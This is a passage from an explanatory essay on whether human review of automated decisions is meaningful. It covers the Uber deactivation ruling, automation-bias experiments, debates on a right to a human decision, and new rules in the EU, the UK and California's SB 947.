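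Nobody knows how far courts will extend the ruling. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the referring court for the claim that lenders draw "strongly" on the scores, and the ruling sets no percentage for "strongly". A detector's vendor may also be in a different legal position from SCHUFA, because when a company only processes essays on a university's instructions, the university normally keeps the main legal responsibility. That might suit the student, who would have one institution to complain to instead of two.

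### The Uber drivers' case

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said its software only detected possible fraud, using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team made the final decision. Written internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well.

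The court found that Uber had not shown how these employees influenced the decisions about three of the drivers. It also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three or let them give their side. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam*, which relies largely on the drivers' account, adds that the employees worked in an office in Krakow and that Uber had not made their qualifications clear. The court concluded that the employees' involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and that Uber had therefore broken Article 22. Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, notes that a lower court had accepted Uber's account.

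The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation. An interview is a good sign of real review but doesn't prove it, since the interviewer can ignore the answers.

The court found that Uber had failed to prove that the Krakow employees' involvement was meaningful. It did not find that they never opened the files. A company that wants to rely on human review therefore needs a record of what the reviewer read and why they agreed with the system. Uber still maintains that people made these decisions, and it said the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances. The Dutch regulator's 2026 fine does not settle the wider question either, because it did not cover permanent deactivations for suspected fraud.

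### Four tests of a review

Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, which Metikoš cites, human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer also needs the evidence and enough time to consider it.

| Test | What to ask | Where a review fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the reviewer cancel the penalty? | Outside dispute bodies can only recommend that a platform restore an account |
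| Evidence | Does she see the original material and the person's reply, or only the score? | Meta sent Appeals Centre Europe the content in very few suspension cases |
| Competence | Does she know the rule, the subject and the software's common mistakes? | Uber did not show what its Krakow staff knew |
| Time | Can she read the file and the reply? | YouTube rejected Nani Josh's appeal in five minutes, by his account |

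A reviewer can have formal authority to overturn a flag but little practical ability to use it. If she has to write a page to overturn a flag but can confirm one with a click, or if her manager treats every reversal as a colleague's failure, she will probably confirm more flags than the evidence supports. A competent reviewer should also know that an AI-writing detector often flags essays that students wrote themselves and then edited with a chatbot, though she doesn't need to understand the detector's mathematics.

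Time is the easiest of the four to estimate. YouTube decided about 7 million complaints in the second half of 2025, many of them probably from advertisers. At five minutes each, they would take about 583,000 hours, which would require about 650 full-time reviewers working 900 hours each in the half-year. At twenty minutes each, YouTube would need about 2,600 reviewers.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect reviewers who pass all four tests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

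| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group classified fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

Training in the use of AI does not seem to eliminate automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. In a small trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had recently completed a course on AI and learned to check its advice. Doctors who received chatbot advice with errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received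 advice without errors.

Reviewers can also miss a bias that runs through many cases. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants after seeing a simulated AI's recommendations. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. In a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice that the software treats two groups differently.

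Some of reviewers' deference to automated systems may be deference to advice in general. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave participants the same recommendation, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more. A dean who reviews a lecturer's accusation may therefore defer to the lecturer as readily as to the detector.

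None of these experiments tested appeals against a penalty. An accused person's reply might make a reviewer more alert by giving her a specific reason to doubt the flag. But she may have both a score and a colleague's decision to defer to.

### When reviewers catch mistakes

Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

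These workers had the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the facts. A reviewer of detector scores often lacks such information. This was also their regular job, whereas a participant in an online experiment has little reason to care about the result.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. A lecturer is unlikely to improve on a good AI-writing detector by rereading the essay and guessing who wrote it, but is much more likely to add useful evidence by asking the student for her drafts, which were not available to the detector.

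The order of the steps also matters. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) made some participants stop and think, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received a suggestion with an explanation. They also liked the procedure less, so an institution that asks its reviewers which system they prefer may choose a worse one. A university could let its reviewer read the essay, the drafts and the student's reply before seeing the score.

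Institutions can measure how often their reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Suppose a university adds 50 invented cases to the queue, each with a high detector score and clear evidence that the student wrote the essay herself, and reviewers clear 20 of them. They caught 40% of the planted mistakes, but with only 50 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%.

### Oversight as an excuse

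Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human review can fail to help and can also do harm. He examined 41 policies. Some ban fully automated decisions, and others require human discretion or meaningful human input. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty software. Officials can answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks the results, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

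In *Loomis*, the court accepted a secret risk score partly because the judge made the final decision. If judges tend to follow the score, their discretion protects defendants less than the court assumed.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to show by testing that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to examine and reject the plan. Robodebt would probably have failed the justification requirement, because averaging people's income could not show when they had earned it. To test its oversight, an agency could plant mistakes for reviewers to find.

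The Allegheny study suggests that Green is too pessimistic about human reviewers if he means all of them. But it also supports his demand for evidence, because the staff there caught mistakes under particular conditions, and another agency cannot assume that its own staff would do as well.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers why someone might want a human to decide their case, such as for accuracy or the chance to take part, and finds that none of these reasons supports a general right to a human decision. People make mistakes, hold prejudices and often give poor reasons for what they do. Human choices also shape every automated system. Huq thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better, meaning a decision from a system that its operators have tested for accuracy and designed to respect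 equality, privacy and due process.

Human review can help innocent people and still make results less accurate overall. Suppose software flags 1,000 people, 50 of whom are innocent. A reviewer clears half of the innocent people but also 4% of the guilty ones. She corrects 25 mistakes and makes 38 new ones, so total errors rise from 50 to 63. Her review is still worthwhile if punishing an innocent person is more than about one and a half times as bad as letting a guilty one go. Most people would agree that it is when the penalty is losing a job or benefit, though perhaps not when it is having a comment deleted.

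Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) defend human judgement for reasons other than accuracy. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgement, because someone who could one day be a defendant understands what the decision means. On this view, sentencing a defendant by computer wrongs him even if a human judge would have imposed the same sentence.

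That argument is stronger for a prison sentence than for a parking fine, and it gives little support to the Krakow reviewers. They were human, but they never heard from three of the drivers, and nothing suggests they considered what losing the account would mean. A better reason for human review of ordinary penalties is that an accused person can raise something nobody planned for. Samir, the invented driver in an earlier example, took long detours because the city had closed a bridge. The fraud model had no input for closed bridges, so it could not have considered his explanation, however well calibrated it was. Huq's well-calibrated system could still make the first decision, as long as a person then listened to Samir.

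### When a second automated check is better

Independent software can sometimes catch more mistakes than a person who defers to the first result. In the earlier example with 1% of students cheating, a detector wrongly flagged 99 honest students. If a reviewer clears only 20% of them, 79 still face a penalty. A second detector with a 1% false positive rate would leave only about one of the 99 facing a penalty, if its errors were independent of the first detector's. It would also miss some of the cheats the first one caught.

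Two detectors trained on similar texts will make some of the same mistakes. If the second repeated 30% of the first one's false flags, about 30 honest students would still face a penalty, fewer than with the deferential reviewer. But a second detector does little to help a student who used a chatbot only to edit her essay, because both detectors may well flag it.

When checking an automated decision, using different data usually helps more than using a different model. A benefits agency that suspects undeclared income could have software check employers' payroll records for each fortnight before anyone contacts the recipient. This would have cleared many people who looked dishonest because Robodebt averaged their income, whereas a second averaging program would have repeated the error.

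An institution could also use the second check to decide where reviewers should spend their time. If reviewers have five minutes for each of 10,000 flags and the two systems agree on 9,000, they could instead spend 50 minutes on each of the other 1,000. This makes sense for a first screening, but the systems may agree on a wrong result, so anyone who disputes a serious penalty should still have a person review it.

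Some decisions are made too quickly for anyone to review in advance. WIE International alleges in a collective claim that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software set each driver's pay and assign rides without human involvement. Nobody could check every fare before a ride began, so if the claim succeeds, useful human review would probably mean approving the pricing rules, auditing the results and answering drivers who complain.

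### New rules in Europe and California

Lawmakers have recently moved in different directions. The table compares what their rules require a person to do.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Anyone seriously affected by a fully automated decision | Intervene on request, where an exception allows the decision |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through apps, including the self-employed | Make every decision to restrict, suspend or close an account |
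| UK data protection law since the 2025 act | Anyone seriously affected by a fully automated decision | Intervene on request, normally after the decision |
| California's SB 947, from July 2027 | Employees | Corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary decision that rests mainly on software |

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, is the strictest of these on account closures. It has no exception for contracts or consent, so a platform could not justify an automated suspension by pointing to its terms of service. The people who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. The platform must give a worker written reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect. If she asks for a review, it must give her a precise written answer within two weeks. These rights also cover decisions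 that software supported but did not make, where Article 22 often does not apply.

Even so, two employees who approve whatever the software recommends would satisfy the words "a human being" unless regulators checked how they worked. Courts will therefore have to decide, as in the Uber case, whether the employees actually reviewed the decisions.

Most workers can't yet rely on the directive, because it takes effect through national laws and most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), citing EUobserver, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had fully complied by then. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that in late November eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft.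 The European Commission can take late governments to court, but for now most of the EU's estimated 43 million platform workers have only the GDPR and existing national law to protect them.

The United Kingdom has relaxed its rules on automated decisions. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* confirms that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made this change, and the general ban now applies only to decisions that use sensitive data. For other serious decisions, an institution may rely on software alone if it tells the person about the decision and lets her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British driver could therefore lose his account before he reaches a person. The act defines a fully automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a purely symbolic review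 should not count, although ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The EU may loosen Article 22 as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to let companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision instead. This would make automatic bans easier for platforms to defend, though users would keep the right to have a person intervene afterwards. EdLaw lists the existing article as still in force in the EU.

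California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on software, a term the law does not define, a person must corroborate the decision using either the data behind the software's output or other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it misleading.

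Allowing a choice between the two kinds of information is a weakness. If Samir were an employee in California, a reviewer could confirm from the original GPS data that he had made six detours and never ask him why. The law requires the employer to notify him when announcing the decision, but by then it may be too late for his explanation to make a difference. He could then ask for a description of the data about him. An earlier draft would have given him a copy of the last 12 months of his data, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), and he could have used it to check each trip.

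Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that it would have imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using the most innocuous tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). Lawmakers also removed account deactivation from drafts of the new law. The new law therefore does not protect app drivers whom companies lawfully treat as contractors, although drivers' cases did much to draw attention to the problem.

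The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, and the act gives employees no separate right to sue, although public prosecutors can seek further remedies. The rule on proof may matter more. Once someone shows that an employer used such software for a dismissal, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it met the review and notice requirements. The employer can keep a record of the review, whereas an employee who did not attend would struggle to prove what happened.
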